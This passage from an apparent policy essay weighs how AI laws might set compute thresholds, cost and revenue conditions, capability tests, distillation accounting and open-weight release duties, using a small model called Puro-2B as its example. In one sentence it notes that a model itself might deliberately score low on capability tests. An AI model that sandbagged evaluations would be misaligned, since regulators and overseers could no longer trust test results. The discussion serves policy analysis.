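Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly and use a broad set of capability tests to recalibrate the threshold. If a model reached a given level with less compute than the previous best, the panel could lower the threshold to match. The choice of tests would affect the result. Puro-2B roughly matches Gopher on MMLU, though Gopher used 34 times as much compute, and it matches PaLM, which used 150 times as much, on the arithmetic test GSM8K. A panel that relied on GSM8K would therefore set the threshold at less than a quarter of the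 level it would choose using MMLU.

### Testing capabilities

A law could regulate models by what they can do. An early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to write this into its compute threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, the compute needed to meet that definition would have fallen automatically. The final version of the bill replaced the definition with a fixed compute threshold and a cost threshold.

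Researchers call this kind of measure effective compute, meaning the training compute that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. The estimate depends on the test used. By the comparisons above, Puro-2B's effective compute is close to 6 × 10^23 FLOP on MMLU and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on GSM8K. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute yet, because there is no standard way to measure it and outsiders may lack the access needed to do so.

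Direct tests for dangerous capabilities would be more useful than a compute threshold, since they could find a dangerous specialized model trained with little compute. Heim and Koessler propose using these tests after a compute filter, but not in place of it, because tests come too late for some precautions and their results are unreliable. A developer, or possibly the model itself, could also deliberately produce a low score.

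Small teams could afford a simple capability test. Running 5,000 multiple-choice questions of 200 tokens each on a model like Puro-2B takes about 4 × 10^15 FLOP, or about one cent of H100 time. Asking every developer who releases a capable model to run such a test and publish the score would add little work. The results could show where closer study is needed, but they would give little evidence of whether the model could guide someone through a dangerous project. Testing for that takes specialists, whom a small team could not pay from a training budget of a few thousand dollars. A public testing body could do this work for the few models with concerning scores.

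### Criteria based on size or spending

Lawmakers can also protect small teams by adding a minimum training cost to the compute threshold. The final version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Developers had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud compute when training began.

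Specifying the price matters because reported costs depend heavily on the accounting method. On rented H100s, Puro-2B's larger run could cost more than five times what its developers reported. Without a standard price, a developer could lower its reported cost by owning its machines and spreading their purchase price over more years.

A cost condition also narrows the law as computing gets cheaper. At $3.25 an hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $230 million, so anyone who crosses the compute threshold also meets the $100 million condition. If prices fell by a third each year, equivalent to 49% more computing per dollar, the cost would drop below $100 million after about two years. Runs above 10^26 FLOP that cost less than $100 million would then be exempt, though the models they produce would be just as capable as before. The exemption would spare small companies the burden but would not address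 the capability they could now afford.

A condition based on revenue, such as the one in California's SB 53, concentrates the strictest duties on companies that can pay for them. It is also consistent with Pilz and colleagues' argument that large investors usually reach new capabilities first. But it would miss a well-funded start-up with little revenue, or a small team that found a cheap way to develop a dangerous capability.

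The number of users is another possible criterion. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with training compute to identify the most widely used models, whose failures would affect the most people. This criterion would exempt nearly all small research projects. But the number of users is unknown before release, and someone could do serious harm with a model that had only one user.

### Counting upstream compute

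A law could count some of the compute that went into earlier models. This would mainly affect large companies that distil a frontier model into a smaller one, since they know which teacher they used and how they trained it. Under Pistillo and Villalobos' allowance for reuse, a distilled model would count as using up to ten times its actual training compute. A model distilled with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25 and exceed the European threshold.

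For Puro-2B, the same tenfold allowance would give 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the European Commission's criterion for general-purpose models but far below the systemic-risk threshold. Adding the training compute of a model the size of Qwen3-235B-A22B would bring the total to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, still below that threshold. But if one of the models that wrote Puro-2B's training text took 10^26 FLOP to train, a rule that counted all upstream compute would place Puro-2B among the largest models in the world.

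Such a rule would therefore have to count only part of the teacher's compute, and any fraction would be somewhat arbitrary. Applying it would also require information that small teams often lack, such as the sizes of the models that generated public synthetic text. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the rule only to teachers that the developer ran itself or paid to use. That would cover deliberate distillation without requiring a university group to trace the origin of every public dataset.

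### Duties on releasing open weights

In Pilz and colleagues' model, developers with less money get each capability later, because they can use only what they can afford to train. Open-weight releases let them avoid that delay. A team with a few thousand dollars can download models that trail the best closed ones by less than a year. A duty that applies before a model's release could therefore affect what many small teams can do, even though only a few large developers would have to comply.

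Pilz and colleagues write that publishing an advanced model's parameters spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly. They want frontier developers to give access only to responsible researchers, under controlled conditions. A milder rule would require the developer to test the model before release, including a version fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, and to withhold the parameters if the tests found a serious danger.

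Such a rule needs its own threshold. If it applied only above 10^25 FLOP, it would miss Qwen3-235B-A22B, which took an estimated 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^24, followed by capability tests, would cover it and still exempt Puro-2B. Small teams would have few direct costs, but they could lose access to models they build on. VibeThinker-1.5B, for example, exists only because Alibaba released the model it was built from. Independent researchers would also find it harder to examine advanced models for faults.

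The rule would do nothing about models that people have already downloaded, or about developers in countries that did not adopt it. It also would not prevent theft of a closed model's parameters. Ansari cites work arguing that restrictions on open-weight models move the risk elsewhere unless governments also control hardware.

If a dangerous capability becomes cheap to train or free to download, governments have to rely on measures that don't depend on finding the developer. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling access to laboratory equipment, so that knowledge from a model isn't enough to make a pathogen. They also suggest that governments pay leading developers to build defensive tools. These measures would work whether training the model took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP, but they take time to put in place, so governments would have to start before the capability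 spread.
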